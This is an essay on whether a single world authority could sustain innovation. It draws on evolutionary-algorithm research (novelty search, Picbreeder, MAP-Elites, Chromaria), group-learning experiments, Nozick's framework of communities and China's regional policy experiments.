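A coordinator that lists five lines falls below 41% only if its judgement is worse than chance, since five random lines would include the right one half the time. This could happen if, say, the prevailing theory ruled out the correct approach. A shorter list requires much better judgement. A coordinator that puts all five teams on its two favourite lines must do about twice as well as chance to match the uncoordinated teams, because two random lines would include the right one only 20% of the time.

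The independent teams have an advantage over a mistaken coordinator only if their judgement is also independent. Suppose they have all absorbed the coordinator's opinions and choose at random from the same five lines. If the right line is among the five, they have only a 67% chance of finding it, whereas the coordinator is certain to. If it is not, they look in the wrong place, as the coordinator does, and also duplicate work.

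### Why would a coordinator fund ideas it doubts?

Defenders of coordination can reply that a coordinator could choose some lines by lottery or fund people who hold minority views. In the example, it could put three teams on its three favourite lines and draw the other two lines at random from the remaining seven. This would beat the uncoordinated teams if the favourites had more than a 17% chance of including the right line. Even three lines chosen at random would have a 30% chance. If all three favourites were wrong, the two random lines would include the right one 29% of the time.

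So the coordinator can protect itself cheaply, but it needs a reason to do so. If it funds only the projects on its own list, it may never learn what it missed, because nobody will be working on the lines it left out. Arrow reported the economist C. J. Hitch's argument that governments are biased against risky projects when they allocate research money, and that they centralize the allocation too much. Arrow thought that better policies could cure the excessive centralization.

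In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Hitch described how such narrowing had happened in American military aviation. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps described the aircraft it wanted in general terms, and any company could build prototypes at its own expense and fly them against its competitors' entries. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force usually compared drawings instead, then paid one company to develop the winning design. Officials justified this by the cost of developing a new vehicle, which had reached between half a billion and two billion dollars. Hitch thought it was hard to choose wisely so early, and that the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was not enough to make the Air Force fund a wide range of designs, though it sometimes paid for two when a programme was very important.

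A list drawn up by experts may also leave out inventors they have no reason to consider. *Science, Technology, and Government*, a strongly pro-market work from the Mises Institute, includes the example of the gyro-compass, which a young German art historian invented. The jet engine came from individual inventors in Britain and Germany who either had no connection with the aircraft industry or did not specialize in engines. These are selected successes, so they don't show that outsiders are worth backing on average. A coordinator that looked at average results might reasonably conclude that they aren't.

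The same problem would affect the lottery. Suppose the coordinator's three favourite lines contain the right one 60% of the time, so that each favoured team succeeds 20% of the time. Each lottery team then has a chance of under 6%. An honest administrator would see the lottery teams succeeding less than a third as often as the favoured ones, and would have good reason to move the lottery's money to the coordinator's next favourites. The lottery is most valuable when the coordinator's judgement is wrong and it doesn't know, and past results give little warning of that. In a divided world, a funder elsewhere with different beliefs might support the abandoned lines. In a singleton, the lottery would survive only if the agency kept to its rule even though its results usually favoured dropping it.

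## The case that variety matters more than competition or coordination

In the example with ten lines of research, the coordinator failed when it trusted a bad estimate of which lines would succeed, and independent teams that shared its opinions did no better. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think such estimates are unreliable whenever a goal is ambitious, because the early steps towards it rarely look like progress. If they are right, a process needs a large stock of different starting points to keep inventing, and whether rivals or a single agency maintain that stock matters less.

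### Why ambitious goals mislead

Lehman and Stanley work on evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly score a population of candidate solutions and copy the best ones with small random changes. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following that score is unlikely to lead to a solution. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

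Stepping stones are the intermediate states on the way to a solution. A search that rewards closeness to the goal discards stepping stones that look like steps backwards. Suppose a program is breeding a two-legged robot to walk, and scores each robot by how far it travels. Early on, the robots that fall furthest forward score best. Walking needs a rhythmic leg movement, but the first robots to attempt one tend to topple over at once, so the program eliminates them.

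This matters less for a modest goal, such as a slightly sharper blade, where each improvement resembles the result. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalizes the contrast into a rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score helps guide the search. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman apply the argument to human achievement, which they treat as a search through a space of possibilities, so that painting a masterpiece means finding it among all possible images. They doubt that setting an objective and measuring progress works for goals much more ambitious than improving a golf swing.

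Physicists' discoveries about nuclear spin in the 1940s led to magnetic resonance imaging, a case cited by Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) in *Divide and conquer*. A committee set up in 1940 to find a way of seeing inside patients would have had little reason to fund that physics. But anyone can find such cases by looking back from a success, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Novelty search

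To test the idea, Lehman and Stanley wrote an algorithm, novelty search, that ignores the goal:

1. Let each candidate act, and describe its behaviour in a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, they used the position where it ended up.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
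4. Copy the highest scorers with small changes, add any sufficiently unusual candidate to the archive, and start again.

Suppose k is 2, so a robot's score is its average distance from its two nearest neighbours, and earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 7 metres is 3 and 4 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 3.5 and the program breeds from it. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to decide when to end the search.

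This takes far fewer trials than testing every possible controller, because many different controllers make a robot end up in the same place and the program rewards only the first few to get there. The experiments also used a breeding method that starts with tiny neural networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. Once the walking robots have tried the simple ways of falling over, they can only do something new by staying upright for longer.

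In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to drive through a maze with dead ends that pass close to the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times. Goal-driven search, which rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, solved the maze in 3 runs (a later passage of the paper gives 4), a version that chose parents at random in 4, and novelty search in 39. On an easier maze, novelty search and goal-driven search both succeeded every time, but goal-driven search needed about three times as many trials.

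The researchers designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it shows that pursuing a goal can be useless, but not how often real problems are like that. The walking robot is a fairer test because it was already a well-known hard problem. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average in fifteen seconds, against 2.9 metres for goal-driven search. Its best robot went 13.7 metres, against 6.8 for the best goal-driven one. The advantage was smaller than in the maze but still substantial.

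In novelty search, robots still compete for places in the next generation, and they win by being different. But one program sets the rules and could change them at any time, so the competition is internal, with no external rivalry.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It showed each user 15 images, each drawn by a small network that computes the brightness of every point from its coordinates. The user picked the ones they liked, and the program produced variations on them. Users could publish a result, and others could continue from it. The community produced recognizable cars, dolphins, butterflies and a much-cited skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull.

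Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, made six Picbreeder images into targets. They used Picbreeder's software but replaced the human users with a score for resemblance to the target. They did 20 runs per image, each with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

| Image | Generations when users first bred it | Runs (of 20) that reproduced it |
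|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

A failed run to reproduce the skull examined 4.5 million images, while the original's line of descent involved about 1,100. Successful copies of the crescent used about 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original, because the score rewarded patching one part of the picture at a time. Woolley and Stanley argue that such patchwork is a poor basis for further evolution.

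The comparison is less even than the table suggests, because Picbreeder's users could breed any image they liked and the researchers picked out the skull afterwards. Woolley and Stanley accept that the software has found the skull only once, but reply that its steady output of interesting images matters more. That is a reasonable standard for open-endedness, but it means that the experiment shows only the weakness of chasing a fixed target. It doesn't show that breeding without a target would reach any particular thing people need, such as a vaccine.

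Picbreeder's community is hard to classify as either competitive or centrally directed. Users built freely on each other's work and did not have to outdo one another. The site's operators could have closed it, but users had no common plan and each chose images by their own taste.

### Competing only with one's own kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution it has already found. Lehman and Stanley suggested combining it with a performance score, and two later algorithms do this by making candidates compete only with similar candidates.

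MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, stores designs in a grid. To evolve fast robots, for example, a programmer might choose height and weight as features and divide their possible values into cells. The program then takes a robot from a random occupied cell, alters it slightly, measures its speed and finds the cell that matches its height and weight. It stores the new robot there if the cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A ten-by-ten grid can therefore hold up to a hundred robots, and a tall, heavy one keeps its place even if every short, light one is faster.

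Novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley published in 2011, scores each candidate separately on how unusual it is and on how many of its nearest neighbours it outperforms. It does not use a fixed grid.

Both let a single agency solve the problem that threatened the coordinator's lottery, where the teams chosen by lot looked like poor value beside the favoured ones. In a grid, candidates are compared only with others of their kind, so an unpromising line survives if it is the best of its kind. One program runs the whole arrangement, without owners or rival authorities.

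The 2011 experiments were small and are best read as the origin of the idea, which others have since used on practical problems. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and revise computer programs and stores them using a method based partly on MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve still needs an automatic test of each program's quality. Such tests are possible for some problems in mathematics and engineering, but for many inventions nobody can write one in advance.

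### Groups that don't share everything

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) describes a human parallel to the robots and pictures. In the experiment, 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to design a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. After the third step on either path, further progress required the third ingredient from both.

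In half of the 24 groups, every player saw everyone else's remedies and scores after each turn. In the other half, the experimenters split each group of six into three pairs. For the first 36 turns, players saw only their partner's results. The experimenters then moved one player at a time into another pair for three turns before sending them back, so that ideas could spread between pairs.

The fully connected groups led at first, but none of the twelve found both third-level ingredients. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven went on to combine them. Copying success held the fully connected groups back. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns almost 70% of the time, so the whole group soon followed whichever path produced the first good result. Starting again on the other path would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, these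 groups stopped improving their remedies by turn 35.

Each student's pay depended on their own score, and nobody lost anything when another player copied them. So variety raised innovation without rivalry, and a central authority created the variety by deciding who could see what. This is the most direct evidence so far that a coordinator could deliberately preserve different lines of work.

However, the experimenters knew the two paths would eventually have to meet, because they had designed the game that way. A real authority would not know which paths to keep apart or for how long. Separation also doesn't always help. Three of the five partly connected groups that failed did so because all three pairs happened to take the same path. An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts found that better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. Mason and Watts's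 players searched a map on which they could jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck in a poor area could leave it in one move.

Derex and colleagues later explored this trade-off in a simulation of 600 people. In their model, improving an item of complexity C requires knowing at least Cʳ different items. When r is 1, a person needs nothing from outside their own line of work. When r is 1.6, improving an item of complexity 3 takes about six items, more than anyone can collect by following a single line.

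In the model, the best way to divide a population depends on r, which represents how much new inventions draw on unrelated old ones. The values of r are assumed rather than measured. With r at 1, one undivided population produced the most complex technology, because many learners kept difficult skills from dying out. Five groups did best with r at 1.3, and ten did best with r at 1.6. Sixty groups of ten people could not retain complex skills in any of the three cases. More travel between groups removed the advantage of dividing people up, since everyone came to know the same things.

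Whether connecting people helps also depends on the goal. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* reports that, in another network model, adding links between people always raised the highest level of development but reduced the number of different traits they invented. For open-endedness, the loss of variety should worry us more.

The groups can be academic fields rather than countries. Derex and colleagues point out that physicists and biologists explore different problems even though the internet gives each access to the other's work. A singleton with ordinary universities would keep at least that much separation.

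### Who decides what counts as different?

Someone has to choose how novelty search measures behaviour, and a poor choice can make the search fail. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give the example of describing a maze robot by the direction it faces at the end. A robot could produce every possible value by spinning on the spot, and the search would produce nothing useful for navigating mazes. Lehman and Stanley tried describing robots only by their distance from the goal, which treats robots in different parts of the maze as the same. Success on the hard maze fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11.

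A rough measure of difference can be good enough. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and told the program only which of the sixteen squares each robot had ended in, the search took about three times as long but still worked. The measure doesn't need much detail, but whoever chooses it needs to know which differences matter. In a maze, location does. In technology as a whole, the differences that matter change as people invent things. An agency that sorted research by industry in 1900 might have had a category each for telegraphs, typewriters and calculating machines, but it would have had none for the computer. Packard and colleagues report one attempt to identify important differences from data, using a learning algorithm that reads a stream of patents and marks a new cluster as interesting when it is statistically strong enough to detect. But that method recognizes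 a new kind of invention only after many people have worked on it.

Picbreeder avoided the problem by having no official measure. Each user applied their own, and an image survived if one person liked it enough to publish it. This is the strongest argument in Lehman and Stanley's work for many independent judges, although the judges did not need to be rivals.

A search that rewards only novelty can also wander. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could do something new just by driving into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-driven search solved it in 2. With the walls in place, a robot could get somewhere new only by learning to steer. The TerraLingua simulation, whose extra novelty was noisy, is a more recent example. Lehman and Stanley proposed adding a minimal criterion, a threshold that a candidate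 must meet to reproduce. In an economy, the equivalent might be that a machine has to work or that somebody has to want it. A market applies such tests without anyone designing them, while an agency would have to choose its own and could set them too high.

### Would the variety last?

Novelty search seems to preserve evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce varied descendants. Doncieux and colleagues ran it for 1,000 generations in three simulated settings, including the maze and a robotic arm that pushes a ball. They found that evolvability stayed high long after the population had reached the limits of what the robots could do, probably because the program always rewards moving to whichever area is least crowded at the moment.

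But a program follows its rule because nothing inside the run can change it. MAP-Elites keeps even its slowest champion, because it has no step for giving that cell to something else. The officials of a world government could drop an unpromising line of work, and their reasons would often be good, since most such lines do fail. Independent ownership protects these lines differently, because someone with their own workshop and savings can continue with an unfashionable idea after everyone else has given it up, without having to persuade anybody that the average result will be good.

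Ownership does not stop people from copying success, though. In two of the partly connected groups in Montpellier, pairs that had started on different paths converged as soon as they met, because one path was more successful at the time. Those groups never found both ingredients. The worldwide convergence of policy that Robin Hanson criticizes may be the same process on a larger scale.

An authority could prevent this by keeping groups apart, but no experiment here tests whether it would continue to keep them apart. The students in Montpellier could not vote to abolish the pairs. If they had been able to vote and had seen the other groups' scores, they might well have abolished them, because the fully connected groups were ahead for the first 36 turns.

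## The case for competition inside a single order

An authority could keep many lines of work alive without managing each one, by setting a few common rules and letting firms, cities and whole societies compete under them. Most states already do something like this when they run markets under one legal system, and even the Soviet Union had rival aircraft design bureaus under a single party. If this can work within a country, it might also work for the whole world.

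Bostrom suggests two forms such competition could take. A superintelligent machine in charge of the world might use evolutionary algorithms, the family of programs that produced the walking robots, to increase the diversity of the society it governed, but only if this helped it achieve its goals. A good singleton of any kind might also maintain "an internal ecology of different societies", which Bostrom offers as a safeguard against the singleton turning bad, not as a source of inventions. On his account, an authority that cared only about preventing war would have no reason to encourage anything new.

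### Nozick's framework

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives a more detailed picture of many societies under one set of rules. The book defends a minimal state, which protects people from force and theft and does little else. In its last chapter, Nozick lists several dozen people, including Moses, Picasso and Einstein, and argues that no single society would be best for all of them. In his view, people should be free to found any community they like and to persuade, but not force, others to join.

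The communities can be much stricter than the state above them. A commune may insist that its members share everything equally, or restrict which books they read, if they joined voluntarily and can leave. The central authority's role is limited to stopping communities from invading one another, settling disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforcing each person's right to leave.

Nozick also argues that the framework would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everyone, because people would still have to find out which one. With what he calls a design device, people work out what the best society would be and then build everything to that pattern. With a filter device, they start from many alternatives and eliminate the ones that fail. A filter usually takes less knowledge, since its designers only have to recognize what they don't want. For example, nobody could specify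 the ideal set of restaurants for a city, but diners can stop going to the bad ones.

In Nozick's framework, people filter communities by moving between them. Communities that lose members shrink, change or close, and founders elsewhere copy the ones that grow. The process can improve itself, because founders learn from better examples and residents who have seen better places become harder to please. Nozick insists on real trials instead of computer simulations, partly because some ideas occur to people only when they try to describe a pattern that has already developed. He also points out that people with records can retry an arrangement their ancestors rejected, whereas in biological evolution a species can't easily recover a mutation it has lost.

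But the filter selects communities that people want to live in, and these need not be inventive. A pleasant town with no laboratories could do well. Nozick accepts this in a footnote, writing that "people are free to stagnate if they wish". He even allows that a society aiming for the best rate of innovation might do better to tax people who don't experiment. Free movement could also reduce variety, since everyone might choose the same kind of community, much as the fully connected players in Montpellier all followed the first good result.

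### China's provinces

Nobody has tried Nozick's framework on a large scale, but in China after 1978, regions competed under an authority that could have stopped them. Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, calls the system "regionally decentralized authoritarian". The Communist Party's central leadership appointed and promoted regional officials, including governors, whom voters would choose in a federation. Provinces, cities and counties ran most of the economy, and around 2002 nearly 70% of public spending took place below the national level.

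That gave officials a reason to compete. When a region grew faster than others, its leader gained power and had a better chance of promotion. Many regional governments responded by encouraging firms outside the state sector, including foreign investors and enterprises run by townships and villages. Xu considers these firms the most important source of growth from the mid-1980s.

China's economy grew by an average of 4.4% a year before 1978 and 9.5% afterwards. Productivity gains, meaning growth that extra workers and capital don't explain, accounted for 11% of growth in the first period and more than 40% in the second, or about half a percentage point a year and then almost four. One party ruled in both periods, so the improvement did not require a rival government inside the country.

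Regions also competed to try out new policies, and Xu reports that almost all the successful reforms began as local experiments. Political scientists describe the usual path from a pilot to a national policy roughly as follows:

1. Local officials try something new, either to solve a pressing problem or to advance their careers. According to *Institutionalized trial and error*, they often have a patron higher up.
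2. Central leaders look for promising results and pick out some places as models.
3. Other regions adopt the model, a stage that Chinese officials call "proceeding from point to surface".
4. The central government writes the lessons into national policy or law.

Household farming is the best-known example. In 1978, villagers in Xiaogang, in Anhui province, secretly divided their collective's land among families. Provincial leaders tolerated the practice, harvests rose, and by the mid-1980s nearly all of China's villages had switched to household farming.

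Regional economies were fairly self-contained, so a failed trial did little damage elsewhere. Pilots also weakened political opposition, since reformers could point to a place where the policy had worked. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008) found the same pattern in the reorganization of state enterprises, which faced opposition from powerful interests and on ideological grounds. The central government approved of local initiative but kept the final decision. A pilot can mislead the government, though, if officials choose a prosperous county and spend heavily to make the policy succeed there, because the policy may then fail in poorer places that get no special help.

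*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* describes a disagreement among scholars about who began the experiments. Some reserve the word "experimentation" for trials started by higher levels of government, while others think the higher levels mostly select grassroots successes. The answer affects what we can learn from China about a singleton. If the centre organized the contest, China shows that one authority can create useful competition. If farmers and local officials acted without permission, it shows only that a weak or distracted authority may fail to prevent competition, whereas a singleton by definition has effective control.

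*Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* supports the second interpretation. Many reforms started with farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials, sometimes without endorsement from above. Bottom-up changes were associated with faster productivity growth, while top-down changes were associated with faster capital accumulation. These associations may not be causal, because local people may have pushed hardest for change in places that were already about to become more productive.

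### What the contest left out, and what recentralization changed

Beijing ranked regions mainly by measurable targets such as economic growth. This is closer to the goal-driven searches Lehman and Stanley criticized than to MAP-Elites, which compares each solution only with similar ones. Xu reports that officials neglected tasks that did not help them win, and that competition sometimes led to races to the bottom. Some regions also protected their own firms from outside competitors, which the national authority was supposed to prevent. Xu thinks a lasting solution would require changing the political system. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, his theory predicts that regional competition can solve the bureaucracy's incentive problems only for a transitional period.

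The balance shifted after Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe a newer procedure for industrial policy, which they call "nationwide coordinated work". The central authorities first publish a document on a reform. Local governments then write their own policies in the direction it sets and report back on their experience. Previously, a local trial could begin before the centre had any policy on the subject.

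Local experiments continued. The Tokyo Foundation found that local governments took most of the initiative in experiments under Made in China 2025, a national plan for upgrading industry. But they were testing ways to carry out an existing plan. A contest like this can find a better way to subsidize robot factories, but it is less likely to produce something the planners never considered. No experiment shows how much China lost through the change, because much else in its economy changed at the same time.

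China is also an imperfect model for a singleton because it had foreign rivals throughout. Its reformers could import machinery and study market economies abroad, so catching up accounted for much of the new productivity. A world government would have nobody to catch up with. It might also have less reason to tolerate the disruption that a regional system like China's brings. In an essay for the Hoover Institution (2025), Xu argues that this system secured the party's survival as well as growth, and a world government's survival might already be secure.

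### Can participants trust the rules?

An authority that runs a contest can usually interfere with it, by rescuing a favoured loser or banning a winner that threatens its power. Participants know this before they decide what to attempt.

Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on one of two projects. The modest project, an improved version of an existing product, has a 50% chance of earning $24 million, so it is worth $12 million on average. The radical project has a 10% chance of earning $150 million, so it is worth $15 million on average. A firm that can bear the risk will choose the radical one. But if it believes there is a 20% chance that the authority would ban the radical product after it succeeded, that project is also worth only $12 million on average. If the firm thinks a ban is any more likely than that, the modest project is the better choice.

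The radical project would remain profitable until firms put the chance of a ban at one in three. So as doubts grow, firms may give up radical inventions well before they cut their research budgets. This could happen even if the authority never banned anything, and its statistics would still show many firms competing and spending heavily on research.

Rescuing losers has a similar effect. If the authority subsidizes an old company so that it keeps its customers, a newcomer has less to gain and the old company has less reason to improve. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of socialist firms that expected the state to cover their losses.

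Governments in a divided world can also ban products and break promises. But an inventor can take a banned product abroad, and a government that keeps breaking its promises may lose investors to its neighbours. Nobody could leave a singleton's jurisdiction, so it would face neither constraint.

China is partly a counterexample. It had no independent judiciary, and its constitution did not protect private property until 2004, yet by then people had been investing in private firms for more than two decades. Xu attributes this to informal protection from some local governments, whose leaders wanted growth. Investors did not have to trust the whole system if they had a local protector whose interests matched theirs. But that protection lasted only as long as the central government tolerated it, and foreign investors had further security because they could build their next factory in another country.

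A singleton that wanted inventions would have a reason to keep its word, since cheating one winner would discourage the next. This reason is weakest when an invention threatens the singleton's power. Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography could make it harder for a strongly centralized singleton to form. If a company inside an established singleton invented a way of communicating that the authority could not monitor, it should expect a ban. The authority would lose some future inventions by suppressing the technology, but might lose its supremacy by allowing it.

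### Constitutions, exits and lotteries

A constitution could forbid such bans and let courts enforce the rule. This might work in a democratic world republic, because a singleton can have separate branches that check one another. But courts depend on other people to carry out their judgments. In existing states, a leader who defies the courts has to worry that soldiers, officials or regional governments will refuse to cooperate. A singleton with automated police and thorough surveillance might not need their cooperation. If some part of society could still successfully resist the authority, the authority would lack the security that Bostrom's definition requires. Nozick left this problem open, writing that he had nothing special to add to the existing literature on how to control a central authority.

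A machine singleton might be able to bind itself more firmly if its builders could make it unable to break a rule. They would then have to write a rule that covered inventions they had never imagined. Nozick wanted to fix only the voluntary character of his framework and leave the details open to improvement, but someone has to interpret those details, and an interpreter can find exceptions.

The right to leave disciplines communities, because badly run ones lose members, but it does not discipline the authority that enforces it, because that authority governs every community people could move to. A satirical story in Nozick's book describes this situation. Everyone owns a share in everyone else, and young people who object are free to leave, but they can only go to Mars, where no settlement has survived longer than six months.

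Even moving between communities can be difficult. Nozick asks what people may take with them, and whether they owe anything to a community that paid for their education on the understanding that they would work there. He also worries that communities will not tell children about alternatives. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* compares this with the 2004 film *The Village*, about a community that keeps its young people ignorant of the outside world. A singleton could do the same to everyone by controlling what people know about the past or about how people live in other regions.

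If the authority allocates some research money or land by a public lottery that anyone can check, officials can't quietly award it to their friends. But the authority still decides who may enter. If a hundred teams apply and officials first exclude the ten with the strangest ideas, those ten have no chance, even if the draw among the other ninety is fair. A lottery also protects a project only at the start, so the company with the uncensorable network could win its funding fairly and still lose its product ten years later.

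These weaknesses matter less for inventions that do not threaten the authority, such as better batteries or vaccines. A singleton could probably run a credible contest for those, since it would gain from the results and lose little by keeping its promises. But threatening and harmless inventions may be hard to tell apart early on. A cautious authority might ban both, and inventors who expect this would avoid any work that could be mistaken for a threat.

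### Where the four positions part

People who favour competition inside a single order can agree with Hayek about markets, with Arrow about paying for research and with Lehman and Stanley about variety. The remaining disagreements concern six points:

- Whether lasting novelty needs rivals. Hanson's examples point one way and novelty search the other.
- Whether one agency can find knowledge scattered among millions of people. It could leave the search to markets, but it would then have to accept results that it disliked.
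- Whether an agency would still want to innovate when nobody could overtake it, even if it could easily afford to.
- Whether a single veto is fatal. The loss depends on how often later inventions would have needed the banned work.
- Whether one AI system can be varied enough. If the same system proposed ideas and judged them, a blind spot could affect both.
- Which arrangement lasts. Rivalry can end in a ruinous war or in one side's victory. A singleton could decay, or it could produce lock-in, a state of affairs that persists indefinitely because the means of changing it are gone.

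## Does lasting novelty need rivals? Evidence from simulated evolution

The history of life happened once and included rivals throughout, so it can't show what evolution would have produced without them. In a simulation, a researcher can run the same world fifty times with a rival species and fifty times without one, and record the full ancestry of every organism.

Experiments in simulated evolution can separate selection from rivalry, which usually occur together in nature. They can also separate both from ecological interaction, in which one organism changes what others can do, whether that helps or harms them. A parasite is its host's rival, for example, but a tree that shades a fern affects it without being its rival.

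### Competition that ran out of novelty

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in the early 1990s as a system of small computer programs that copy themselves, share one memory and compete for processor time. Copying errors produced variants, which came to include parasites and programs that took processor time from others to reproduce. Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, gives each program private memory, and researchers can reward programs with extra processor time for doing calculations.

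Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that both of these worlds produced a rich diversity of organisms at first but ultimately petered out, which suggests that competition alone is not enough for lasting novelty.

Standish also measured complexity during a Tierra run of six billion instructions, in which programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. For each kind of program, he counted the positions where a mutation would change how it interacted with other programs. An 80-instruction program present at the start had 62 such positions. A 397-instruction program that appeared about halfway through had only 28, so most of its length was padding. He noted that the run was not especially long.

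The usual explanation is that the programs quickly adapt to a simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. Ray tried to provide a richer environment by running Tierra across the internet, but the team had not yet produced growth in complexity when Standish wrote. Avida's researchers increased complexity by rewarding a sequence of arithmetic tasks, though people had to choose the tasks. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* reports the criticism that Avida needed such tasks because its organisms did not interact directly. Tierra's organisms did interact, but that was not enough to sustain novelty.

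### Evolvability without a contest

Competition might still be necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. Biologists often attribute the rise of evolvability to pressure to adapt. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) tested whether evolvability could rise without that pressure, using five models in which no organism could reliably outcompete another.

The simplest model has 40,000 organisms. Each inherits a position on a grid, which stands for its niche, or way of life, and an evolvability, which is the chance that a mutation moves it one square. All the organisms start in the central square with an evolvability of 5%. Evolvability also mutates occasionally, rising or falling by a small amount. No organism has an advantage over any other, so which lineages survive depends on luck, a process called genetic drift.

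After 3,000 generations, the average evolvability of the population had not changed significantly, but the average per occupied square had risen. For example, if eight organisms with an evolvability of 4% remain in the starting square and two with 9% have each moved to a square of their own, the average is still 5% over the ten organisms but 7.3% over the three squares. An observer who averaged over ways of life instead of organisms would wrongly conclude that organisms in general had become more evolvable.

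Lehman and Stanley then replaced the points on the grid with two million simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. A robot's niche was the square of a maze where it finished. Its evolvability was the number of different squares that robots one mutation away from it could reach, rather than a value it simply inherited. Again, drift spread evolvable robots across more niches without making them more common.

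Two further models added population growth. In the grid version, every organism leaves two offspring, but each square holds only five organisms, and the program discards any that arrive once a square is full. Evolvable organisms are more likely to reach empty squares, where they have room to multiply. Their descendants therefore make up a growing share of the population, and average evolvability rose across all organisms, not just per square. The maze robots showed the same rise when the program limited how many could occupy each niche.

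The last model used the breeding method from the novelty-search experiments, which lets networks keep adding connections. Evolvability rose significantly more when a robot's behaviour determined its niche than when the program assigned niches at random. So the rise depended on robots finding different things to do, not just on dividing them into groups.

These models show that evolvability can increase without pressure to outcompete anyone, but not that it increased this way in nature. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues repeatedly forced bacteria to switch between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated easily and acted as a switch between them, so natural selection can favour evolvability directly. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolution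 takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* that self-replicating programs also became more evolvable in changing conditions. Some gained mutations that readily restored adaptations to earlier environments, while higher mutation rates helped programs adapt to entirely new ones. In both studies, the pressure came from changing conditions, not a rival species.

Evolvability is also only a capacity to produce novelty, which doesn't guarantee that novelty will last. The maze has 400 squares, so once a population can reach all of them, no new squares are left.

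### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, tried to list what a world needs if its organisms are to keep finding new things to do. They proposed four conditions:

1. Organisms must face a minimal criterion for reproducing, and it must be neither trivial nor too demanding.
2. New organisms must create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees.
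3. Organisms must decide for themselves where and with what they interact, because no designer could foresee every opportunity.
4. Nothing in the way organisms are encoded should limit how large or complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left rivalry off the list, because judging organisms against one another may eliminate those that would have led to something interesting.

Chromaria is a simulated world built to test the conditions for lasting novelty. Its creatures are coloured shapes that sense the colours around them and move about. Each gets one attempt to plant itself, and succeeds only if the colours on the ground are close to its own. At first the only suitable places are along a coloured border. But planted bodies stay where they are, so a creature with a new pattern gives later creatures somewhere new to plant. Every creature that plants successfully joins a queue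 of parents and eventually reproduces.

In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, which removed the second condition and left them only the border and the white background to match. Soros and Stanley ran ten standard worlds and ten controls, each for 50,000 reproductions. Creatures spread into new places and colours in every standard run and in none of the controls. Their paths in the standard runs were also about two and a half times as varied as in the controls in one colour scheme, and over three times as varied in the other. Neither version had fighting or predators, so the difference came from whether creatures could make use of one another's bodies.

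In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley then tested the first condition by changing how closely colours had to match. They did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions and recorded how many of 216 colour groups the creatures reached. Each run took five to seven days.

| Required match | Runs | Colour groups reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
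| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world barely changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 on average | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour, with less order |
| No requirement | 10 | 216 | Early chaos, then stagnation |

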